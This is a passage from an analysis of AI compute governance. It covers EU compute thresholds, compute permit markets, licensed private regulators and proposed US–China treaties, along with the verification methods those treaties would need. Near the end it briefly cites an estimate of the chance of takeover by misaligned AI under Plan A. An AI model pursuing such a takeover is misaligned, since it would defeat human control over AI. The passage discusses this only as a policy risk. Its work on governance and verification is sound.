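For some of the others, Epoch AI estimated training compute from test scores. It checked this method on models with known compute and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. The method is also circular as a check on the law, because it infers compute from capability while the law uses compute to indicate capability.

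xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The forecast assumed that the compute used in the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold each year, which is a tenfold increase about every year and a half.

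A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are far from the most advanced, even though the EU's strictest rules are meant for the most advanced models. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but it had not committed to doing so by April 2026, when *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were about to cross it. In September, Ansari still listed the threshold at 10^25.

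### A filter that can miss

*The Role of Compute Thresholds* defends the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". On this view, it matters little that compute is a poor measure of danger, because the threshold only selects models for closer examination, such as a capability evaluation, which can then clear the harmless ones. Crossing the threshold is also too expensive to happen by accident. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, so university laboratories and most start-ups stay below the threshold.

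*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere at the time, calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her employer stood to gain from lighter rules, but the objection doesn't depend on that. Later scrutiny can clear models that a threshold catches unnecessarily, but it can't catch the ones the threshold misses, because nobody examines them.

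Some dangerous models have always been small. Researchers once reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed tens of thousands, including known chemical weapons. Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the order was revoked. The EU threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so it would not cover such tools however much compute was used to train them.

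For general-purpose models, a compute threshold works better for new dangers than for old ones. The developers with the most compute can use the better algorithms too, so they will usually be the first to reach a new capability, using well over the threshold amount of compute. That gives governments time to study the capability and prepare defences before smaller developers catch up. If the compute required falls sixfold each year, a capability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP takes about 15 months to drop below a threshold of 10^25, after which a developer can reproduce it without notifying anyone.

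Raising the EU threshold to 10^26, as in California and New York, would remove those 15 months and exempt many developers whose models are no longer remarkable. Which effect matters more depends on whether the law is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day or every model that can do serious harm. The AI Act's definition suggests it is meant to cover the most advanced models, which supports a higher threshold. But a model that could help someone build a weapon does not become safer when a better model comes out.

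The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold could fill part of this gap. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model, but the panel first has to learn what the model can do, and developers have no duty to run the necessary evaluations on models below the threshold. California's law contains no power to designate individual models. It requires the state's technology department to recommend changes to the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

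## Proposals for compute permits and licensed private regulators

A 30 percent error in a developer's FLOP count rarely matters when the law only sets a threshold, but it would change how much the developer owed if developers had to pay for each unit of compute. Two proposals from early 2026 would make them pay, through permit markets modelled on carbon trading. A third, much older idea is for governments to license private firms as regulators.

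### Permits weighted by risk

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, by Joel Christoph, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, proposes capping the total compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period. A regulator would identify these runs using compute thresholds and other signs of capability. Developers would need tradable permits denominated in units of compute. Random audits and escalating penalties would make cheating more expensive than complying, and revenue from permit auctions could pay for auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them.

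Christoph would regulate compute because cloud companies already log it and bill for it, whereas judging a model's capabilities is subjective. But the scheme brings subjective judgement back through a risk multiplier. Independent evaluations would inform this number, and a developer with stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse would need fewer permits for the same run:

*permits needed = compute × risk multiplier*

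Christoph gives no values for the multiplier, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a permit covers 10^24 FLOP and a developer plans a run of 10^26 FLOP. The developer needs 80 permits if the evaluator sets the multiplier at 0.8, and 150 if the evaluator sets it at 1.5. The difference is 70 permits, or $70 million if a permit costs $1 million. Renting the chips for the run would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour each. A developer with a multiplier of 1 that under-reported the same run's compute by 30 percent would need 30 fewer permits.

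If the fine for each missing permit is three times the permit price *p*, Sigman's condition for compliance becomes

*d > p / (3p + p) = 25 percent*

The permit price cancels out, so a higher price would not make cheating more attractive, unlike in the EU's carbon market. A detection probability above 25 percent seems achievable for large training runs because auditors can compare the declared compute with the developer's chips, running time and electricity use.

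The same calculation is little help with the multiplier. A developer that persuades an evaluator to award 0.8 when 1.2 would have been fair saves 40 permits on this run. Unless the developer lied to the evaluator, it has broken no rule, so an auditor has no violation to detect. Carbon offsets had the same weakness, since their sellers gained from a generous baseline even if every meter was accurate.

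Lenient evaluators would also raise the effective cap on compute. If the regulator issues 1,000 permits and the average multiplier is 1, developers can use 1,000 units of compute. If the average falls to 0.8, they can use 1,250. This increase is appropriate if their safeguards have improved, but if evaluators have only become more lenient, the cap has risen by a quarter without the regulator deciding to raise it.

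A developer also wants to know before training how many permits it will need, but evaluators cannot test a model before it exists. They could judge the developer's safeguards and earlier models instead, or they could revise the multiplier after training and demand more permits when the developer has already paid for the training run.

### Equal compute, unequal risk

Compute is easy enough to count that financial markets are preparing to trade it. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes planned futures contracts on the rental price of Nvidia chips. Each contract represents 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month, with separate contracts for the H100 and the newer B200. According to The Information's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, CME had hoped to launch them as early as October 2026 but would not have regulatory approval by then. Traders in these contracts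 need a reliable rental price and can ignore what the chips are computing, but a market meant to reduce risk must take that into account.

Even supporters of compute thresholds are cautious about the link between compute and risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute's correlation with risk perhaps its most controversial feature, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute thresholds should not directly determine high-stakes decisions about which risks are acceptable. A permit market without a multiplier would come close to using compute this way, because the permit price of a training run would depend only on its compute.

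Christoph's multiplier is meant to correct this. It resembles the trading ratios that Chan and colleagues suggested for sulphur dioxide, which does more harm in some places than in others. But while those ratios would be based on wind patterns and population counts, the multiplier would be based on tests of AI models and opinions about safeguards, which are much less reliable than the FLOP count they are supposed to correct.

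Developers could also shift to compute that needs no permit. Christoph's permits would cover training runs, including reinforcement learning if the regulator counted it. They would not cover compute used to answer questions, so a developer short of permits could train a smaller model and let it reason for longer on each question.

Better algorithms would weaken the cap every year. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, the regulator would have to lower the cap by five-sixths annually to stop developers from doing more with their permits. Even at the low estimate of a twofold improvement, it would have to halve the cap every year. No pollution market has tightened its cap that fast. The market would also have few participants, since only a handful of companies train the largest models, and one of them could buy up permits to hold back its rivals.

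Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and presents permits as one layer of regulation alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. He expects it to be hard to decide which runs are high-stakes, stop developers from splitting workloads to stay below the threshold, and keep monitoring from becoming government surveillance of private research. The sharp cutoff would encourage splitting. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a run just above it would need about 100 permits, while a run just below it would need none.

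Christoph replies that bank regulators face similar problems. They require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, although banks try to game the risk weights. He concludes from this and from carbon markets that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". Banking is an awkward precedent, however. Before the 2008 financial crisis, private agencies' ratings helped determine how much capital banks needed for some mortgage securities, a role much like that of the evaluations behind Christoph's multiplier. Many securities with top ratings turned out to be very risky.

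Christoph is probably right that a price on compute would do more than no price, since it would at least make large training runs more expensive. But governments can also charge every developer the same price per unit and require all of them to meet a minimum safety standard. Montero studied a similar hybrid for pollution. Developers would have less reason to exceed the standard, but evaluators would have no discounts to grant, and their mistakes would not change how much compute the cap allows.

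A permit could also apply to building chips instead of using them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap their production of robots and compute and sell permits to the highest bidder. The paper compares the permits to a tax on capital that is harder to evade because companies pay before they build. Inspectors would count chips at a few factories, which is simpler than auditing every training run, but the permits would not distinguish a chip used for dangerous training from one used for weather forecasts. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, quotes an American cap for 2032 of 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips. It predicts that the caps would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

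### A market for efficient computing

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a market with different aims. They want to reduce AI's carbon emissions and help universities and small companies compete with the largest developers. Their cap would apply only to inference, the computing a model does when people use it, because they think a cap on training would damage research. They estimate that OpenAI handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day, which takes close to 10^27 FLOP a year and produces around 350 tons of carbon dioxide a day.

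Companies above a certain size would receive free allowances for the power they use on inference. Bornstein and Bedi chose free allowances because they fear that companies would move abroad if they had to buy them. Company *i* would receive

*Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ*

Here *O* is the company's output, measured in FLOP, and *B* is a benchmark for the power each FLOP should take. *C* is an adjustment the regulator could raise for a company that runs on hydropower or lower for one that burns fossil fuels or has broken the rules. If the company actually uses *E* units of power per FLOP, its allowances cover *A/E* FLOP.

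Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computing, the benchmark is one allowance per unit, and *C* is 1 for both. Each receives 100 allowances. The efficient company needs only 0.8 allowances per unit, so it can sell 20. The inefficient company needs 1.25 per unit, so it must buy 25 more or do less computing. A small company with efficient software could therefore earn money by selling allowances to a larger, less efficient rival.

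Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would compute less under this system. In their model, a company that performs *x* FLOP has a loss, or error, of *1/x^k*, where *k* determines how quickly more computing reduces the error. Each FLOP costs *a* in electricity and other expenses. The company wants to keep the sum of its error and its costs as low as possible. It stops adding compute when one more FLOP would reduce the error by exactly *a*, which gives

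*x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))*

With tradeable allowances, each FLOP also costs *b*, the price at which the company could have sold the allowance or must buy another. The best choice is now

*x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))*

This is smaller whenever *b* is above zero. If *k* is 1 and *a* and *b* are both 0.01, computing falls from 10 units to about 7.1. The number of free allowances does not appear in the result, so it changes the company's wealth but not how much the company computes.

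The proof depends on two assumptions that the allocation formula may undermine. It takes the allowance price as given, but the price would fall to nothing if the regulator issued more allowances than companies needed, as happened in Europe's carbon market in 2007. It also covers a single year and treats each company's allocation as fixed, whereas the formula bases the allocation on the company's own output, which Bornstein and Bedi suggest measuring with something like the EU's two-year rolling average. A company that computed more this year would then receive more free allowances later. For a company exactly at the benchmark, each extra unit of computing would eventually bring back about one allowance, so most of the incentive to compute less would disappear. The incentive to use less power per FLOP, which matters more for efficiency, would remain.

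Measuring power makes sense for this purpose because electricity meters are accurate and emissions can be estimated from the source of the electricity. The scheme was not designed to prevent catastrophes and would do little to prevent them. A typical answer takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, so instructions for a weapon would use a negligible share of a company's allowances. Efficient algorithms weaken Christoph's cap, but Bornstein and Bedi want to encourage them. Their example of success is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that responded to a chip shortage by getting strong performance from less compute.

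### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a market in which AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators, an idea they first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works for Anthropic, which would be one of the companies required to buy these services. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry standards bodies have more of this knowledge but were not elected to decide how much discrimination or danger is acceptable.

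Under one proposal, a government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company in a field would have to hire one. Each regulator would write rules, run tests or build monitoring software, and could fine its customers. The government would audit the results and could suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that fell short. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience, since all of them would have to meet the government's required outcomes.

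Countries could license different regulators without agreeing on one standard. In Hadfield and Clark's example, some regulators of facial recognition check whether the training data represent the population, others run statistical tests on the results, and one asks panels of citizens whether the system treats people fairly. Each country would license the regulators whose methods it trusted, and a company could choose a regulator licensed in the markets it wanted to enter.

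The closest precedent is American securities regulation. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points to FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. But FINRA has no competitors, and the agency approves its rules instead of judging it by outcomes. Its record therefore can't be used to tell whether the two distinctive parts of the proposal, competition between regulators and oversight based on outcomes, would work.

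### Outcomes that governments can count

A government can only license regulators by results if it can measure those results. The difficulty varies greatly among the examples that Hadfield and Clark and Hadfield use:

| Required outcome | Possible measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers | Accidents per mile | Serious accidents are rare, so the cars must drive a long way first |
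| Hiring software does not discriminate unlawfully | Differences in how it treats groups of applicants | Many statistical measures exist, and they are incompatible with one another |
| A model does not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do | Experts' judgement of test results | Nobody can wait for attacks and count them |

For self-driving cars, the government could compare regulators by their customers' accident rates without understanding the cars' software. Hadfield relies on this kind of comparison when she argues that governments can judge performance without knowing the right way to achieve it.

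Comparing private regulators' records does not work for rare disasters. Suppose a good regulator keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe among its customers at 0.1 percent and a careless one lets it rise to 0.2 percent. After ten years, the good regulator has a 99 percent chance of having had no catastrophe, and the careless one has a 98 percent chance. Their records would almost certainly look identical, although one had allowed twice the risk.

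Hadfield and Clark illustrate their proposal with the example of biological weapons. Private regulators would organise red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to give dangerous help. A government panel of experts would license regulators whose methods gave "high confidence" that a model could not be made to help non-state groups produce certain toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence, and their general principle might develop into specific metrics over time. Hadfield and Clark call this a focus on outcomes, but until such metrics exist the panel would be judging the quality of a test, which is closer to approving a procedure than to measuring a result. That may still be better than letting developers judge their own tests.

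A government could choose a simpler measure, as China has. According to Hadfield and Clark, a Chinese standard requires chatbots to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a sample of permitted ones. Anyone with the questions can check the result. But the score only measures how a chatbot handles those questions, and a private regulator paid to help its customers pass would have little reason to look for dangers the questions don't cover.

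Hadfield acknowledges that there is no established science for evaluating AI risks and that current red-teaming is largely improvised. She expects the market to attract the investment needed to develop that science. This might work, because companies would have to pay for testing and private regulators would earn more if they found cheaper and better methods. But until those methods exist, the government would have trouble telling a better method from a merely cheaper one, and customers would prefer the cheaper one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that mandatory audits could similarly encourage auditors to "churn out" poor work.

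Hadfield's answer to this temptation is that a regulator caught failing would lose its licence and, with it, all its customers. That penalty is so large that even a modest chance of detection might deter cheating. But the government still has to detect the failure and be willing to act on it. If only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, they may not provide enough business for several regulators. Revoking a licence could then leave one regulator with a monopoly, or no regulator at all.

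Hadfield and Clark discuss two cases in which governments relied on private checks and failed to supervise them. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before 2008 and were shielded from liability for their errors. Before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the US aviation authority let Boeing certify much of its own work and had too little funding to oversee it properly. Hadfield and Clark conclude that a system of licensed private regulators would need well-funded public oversight and technical experts inside government. It might need fewer experts than direct regulation, because the government would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

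### Pressure from customers and investors

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) discusses four market mechanisms that do not need a licensing system: insurance, independent audits, purchasing standards and investor due diligence. A hospital could refuse to buy software that had not passed an audit, and an investor could demand a lower share price from a developer that would not disclose its test results. All four mechanisms depend on standardised disclosure, because customers and investors cannot compare companies that report different things in different ways.

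Tomei and colleagues express the value of an AI investment as

*risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)*

where *E(X)* is the expected financial return, *σ(X)* measures how much the return could vary, and *λ* is the investor's dislike of risk. If a project has an expected return of $10 million and a standard deviation of $4 million, an investor with a *λ* of 0.5 values it at $8 million. Should an audit halve the standard deviation, the value rises to $9 million, so the developer would gain from an audit that cost less than $1 million.

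But *X* is the investor's return, which does not include harm to other people unless the company has to pay for it. If the same project had a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage to outsiders, the expected damage would be $100 million, ten times the expected return. An investor who expected the company to avoid paying for that damage would still value the project at $8 million, even if the company fully disclosed the danger.

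## Proposals for a treaty limiting AI training

Countries have much the same incentive as that investor. A state that builds powerful AI first keeps most of the gains, while the danger falls on everyone, so a state that holds back alone gives up the gains and is still exposed to the danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They and the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting non-profit, have each drafted a deal in which the United States and China would slow down together and check on each other.

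### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work there. They want to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, until somebody knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

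These limits are very low. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would have banned both. At $2 an hour per chip, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million and 10^22 about $14,000, so many university projects would need approval. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting a limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

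Because better algorithms would weaken these limits, the treaty would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. An executive council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would run the system and could change the limits. Countries that refused to comply would face sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their AI projects.

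Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, might expose sensitive information, and could give authoritarian governments new tools. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Someone who thinks that risk is close to zero would see little reason to accept them. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

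### A slowdown instead of a halt

The permits for robots and compute described earlier come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, a year-by-year scenario presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. Hamamoto (2026) summarizes it in detail in *What Is AI 2040?* In the scenario, the United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. All new training stops while the two countries count each other's chips, but companies can keep running their existing models. Training resumes in 2030, with almost all research made public. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, developers pause again to work on making it trustworthy. A careful move toward superintelligence begins in 2040, ten years later than the project expects without a deal.

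Thomas Larsen, the lead writer of Plan A, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The project expects an indefinite halt to break down, so it does not recommend one. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, cites New START as an example in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Russia suspended that treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, in 2023, and it expired in 2026. Alexander also expects that better chips and algorithms will eventually let a university-sized computer train a dangerous model, making a deal impossible to verify.

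The two plans need different measurements. MIRI's limit is a fixed number of FLOP. Under Plan A, the two governments would set a ceiling on what AI models can do and raise it together, so they would have to measure capabilities as well as compute.

### How many chips would stay hidden

Neither plan works if a country can keep a large stock of secret chips. Alexander reports that under Plan A the two governments could locate all but 1.5 percent of existing AI chips. Hamamoto checked this against the scenario and found a slightly different claim, that after a year each side is confident the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its compute.

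In the scenario, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100) declare their chips first. Within a year, governments have accounted for every company that holds more than 0.001 percent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. They cannot trace about 1 percent of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners have scrapped the chips. Satellite images later reveal data centres that hold half of the untraced chips, and the governments offer money and an amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

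If 2,800 chips are 0.001 percent of the world's total, the total is about 280 million and 1 percent is 2.8 million, which would be far too many for MIRI's treaty. A company with 2,800 chips, the level at which Plan A starts to count holdings, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten days. Scher and colleagues want a treaty as soon as possible, partly because there are fewer chips to find now than there will be in 2029, so the comparison is a little unfair to them.

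Plan A can tolerate more hidden chips because it only has to keep a secret project far behind the public ones. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in compute makes AI-driven research six times slower, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8 times. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with 1.5 percent as much compute would take about 26 times as long, with a range of 10 to 44 times. An advance that took one year at full speed would then take a secret project at least a decade, which matches Alexander's figure. But the writers disagreed about secret projects and remain very uncertain. A country that stole an advanced model would also have a head start, and the writers do not know whether anyone can prevent such thefts.

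Today's export controls give some idea of how hard chips are to track. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these chips, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. American officials have hidden tracking devices in some shipments, but Fortune (2025) reported that they did this only in cases already under investigation.

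Even 1.6 million chips would be less than 1 percent of the stock in the scenario, so Epoch AI's estimate does not contradict Plan A's. A treaty would also provide tools that export controls lack, including Chinese customer records and inspectors inside China. But the upper estimate of smuggling is more than five times the lower one, which suggests nobody can yet count hidden chips to within 1 percent of the total. New chips would be easier to track because they come from only a few factories. The hardest case is a government that hides chips itself, because an amnesty for smugglers would not persuade it to stop.

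### Compute accounting

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work of verification into four tasks:

1. Confirm that declared uses of compute are true, so that each model and its outputs really came from the process its developer described.
2. Confirm the results of evaluations, or more generally that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require.
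3. Account for everything that known AI data centres did.
4. Rule out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

The third task is compute accounting. An inspector works out how much computing the chips in a data centre could have done, subtracts the uses its operator declared, and asks about the difference:

*unexplained compute = what the chips could have done − declared uses*

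Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. Over 30 days at 40 percent utilisation, they perform about 2.07 × 10^25 operations. If the operator declares only 1.9 × 10^25, the undeclared 1.7 × 10^24 would be enough for a training run that MIRI's proposed treaty would ban. But if utilisation was really 37 percent, the chips performed about 1.92 × 10^25 operations, and the operator declared almost all of them.

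An inspector therefore has to know utilisation to within two or three percentage points, and the allowable error shrinks for larger data centres and longer periods. In a year, the same chips perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, so an error of 1 percent amounts to more than twice MIRI's limit. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring physical signs of activity such as power use. They list two problems as unsolved, predicting the best utilisation a given task can achieve and predicting the power it should draw.

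The methods that Scher and colleagues cite from Baker and colleagues were designed for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 1,000 chips for about a month, so MIRI's treaty would require finer measurement than these methods were designed to provide.

### Checking a small sample

Even when the totals match, an operator may have described training as something else. Inspectors can check for this by repeating a few of the declared computations, chosen at random. Repeating all of them would require as many chips as the data centre has.

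The operator first gives the inspector a hash of the record of each computation. A hash is a short code calculated from the record that would change if anyone altered the record, but it reveals nothing useful about the contents. The inspector then picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to enter the matching records into a secure computer, which repeats the computations and compares the results. The operator cannot prepare false records for the chosen cases because it has to hand over the hashes before it knows which ones the inspector will pick. MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) recommends a system of this kind that engineers could add to existing data centres.

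If the inspector checks a share *s* of all computations and *n* of them are undeclared, the chance that all *n* escape is

*(1 − s)^n*

Checking a random 0.1 percent of a data centre's computations would miss all of 3,000 undeclared ones with a probability of 0.999^3,000, or about 5 percent. The chance is 37 percent for 1,000 undeclared computations and less than 1 in 20,000 for 10,000. It does not depend on the size of the data centre, so the same sampling rate works for small and large sites.

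Three thousand small computations use very little compute in total. A 10,000-token answer from the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples takes 8 × 10^15 FLOP, so 3,000 such answers add up to about a forty-thousandth of MIRI's limit. A banned run split into computations of that size would need about 125 million of them, and the sample would almost certainly include at least one.

This calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every false record in the sample. If a check catches only one false record in ten, the chance that all 3,000 checks find nothing rises from 5 percent to 74 percent. Recognising false records takes some care, because even an accurate record may not exactly match the inspector's rerun. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. Sampling also cannot reveal a computation that nobody recorded, or anything at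 a secret site.

*Fides*, an open-source test program, simulates an operator that hides a small amount of training in its ordinary work. One round of checks catches the operator about 46 percent of the time, and ten rounds catch it more than 99.7 percent of the time. The program uses real cryptography but simulated data, so it confirms the mathematics but does not show that inspectors could recognise training in a real data centre.

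### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. They think each one could verify compliance on its own if fully developed.

| Layer | What it would provide | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what each chip did | Some are already common, but rivals may not trust the chips' makers |
| Network taps | Copies of the data that pass between chips | Needs new hardware and ways to analyse the data |
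| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signs, to check declared totals | Needs new sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and better models of AI workloads |
| Whistle-blower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a breach | Ready to set up |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Possible now |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use for other treaties, and needs no permission |

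The three layers that governments could use soonest all depend on people. Baker and colleagues cannot say how well these layers would work, because that depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after many years.

Using several layers of verification helps less if they share a weakness. Three independent layers that each had a 50 percent chance of finding a breach would together find it 87.5 percent of the time. But a small and loyal team is hard to catch through whistle-blowers, interviews or spies, so all three may well fail together. Network taps and sensors would not depend on anyone's loyalty, which is the best reason to build them. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

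In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also finds workable approaches for some agreements, but sees severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons.

### The state of the engineering in late 2026

According to Fortune (2026), leading figures from the major AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

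Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes two small pilots under way that summer. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and building a system that repeats some of the rack's computations to check them. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which should make its results more credible than a company's report on its own product.

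Amodo has also reviewed progress on the 17 pieces of engineering its approach needs. *Fides* reports that Amodo graded four as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one as uncertain. These add up to 18, so one of the numbers must be wrong, but most of the work was clearly behind or not yet begun. The uncertain item was memory wiping, which means proving that a rack has erased everything it should not keep.

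AI chips exchange data as light in optical fibres, and a network tap diverts part of that light to a recorder. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* leaves open whether the remaining signal would need amplifying and whether factories could make enough taps in time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording the data that enter and leave a whole cluster instead of monitoring each chip. This method would help only with known data centres.

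Alexander thinks the equipment for Plan A could be ready in one to two years. He has recommended grants to groups that are building it, so he knows the work but also has a stake in it. His estimate looks optimistic because so much of the engineering is behind schedule, and a system that works on one rack still has to work in data centres with thousands. But governments have spent very little on this so far, and a serious effort could move much faster.

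### Inspection and secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspection can be dangerous. Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also learn how to attack it, but if they see too little, the state can cheat. A deal is possible only when some level of inspection avoids both problems.

Compliance with an AI treaty is difficult to verify because the evidence is itself valuable. To prove that a data centre only answered customers' questions, an operator might have to reveal the questions, the model and the code. A large model would take a long time to smuggle out through a slow network connection, but an engineer could write a useful algorithm on a sheet of paper.

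Hashes can limit what an inspector learns, since the inspector sees only codes and a pass or fail result. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the two sides need to trust only simple analog parts that both can inspect. But the system still needs a secure computer to repeat the sampled computations. The inspector has to trust it to report results accurately, and the operator has to trust it not to leak information. The paper proposes repeating the work on several computers and comparing the results, which is a good way to detect false results but does less to prevent leaks.

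Plan A would avoid part of the problem by making almost all research public and keeping only customers' use of the models private. Governments could not steal training methods that were already public, but secret projects could use them too. Plan A would therefore have developers seek progress mainly by using more compute, because a government can shut down a data centre but cannot withdraw a published algorithm. America would also have to give up its lead, which a US president may find harder than admitting inspectors.

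Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring might also concentrate domestic power in whoever controls it, especially if the same device could switch chips off. They would require several parties to approve any shutdown and would exempt small-scale computing from monitoring. MIRI's threshold of 10^22 FLOP makes that exemption harder to keep.

### After a breach

Even if inspectors discovered that a country had trained a banned model, no authority above the two governments could make that country delete it.

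Plan A would put each country's new data centres within the other's reach. China would build in Canada, and the United States would build in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy them first. Each side would therefore lose its own chips by breaking the deal. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi collects objections, including one from a reader who could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on these terms. The arrangement would also not put chips hidden at home at risk.

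Small or ambiguous breaches may be a bigger problem, as they were with nuclear tests. A treaty could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach in itself, and Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation works roughly this way. With such a rule, both governments would at least agree on what had happened. They would still have to decide what to do, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how to make compute visible but gives no procedures for making decisions.

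Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes a broader version of this complaint and supports it with the writers' own estimates. They give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening and, if it does happen, about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6 percent per year. The writers reply that a plan can be worth recommending even if it is unlikely. One of them, Eli Lifland, estimates a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A and 25 percent in an all-out race, though he has little confidence in the exact figures.

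If Plan A collapsed, it could leave the world in more danger than before. Under the plan, countries keep building chips while the rules restrict how developers use them, and by 2034 the world has the equivalent of 60 billion H100s. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls this stockpile "dry tinder" because governments could quickly turn the chips to dangerous research if the deal failed. The AI Futures Project takes the objection seriously and suggests that somebody work out a version that mainly limits the number of chips, which would also be easier to enforce.

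### Whether the limit tracks danger

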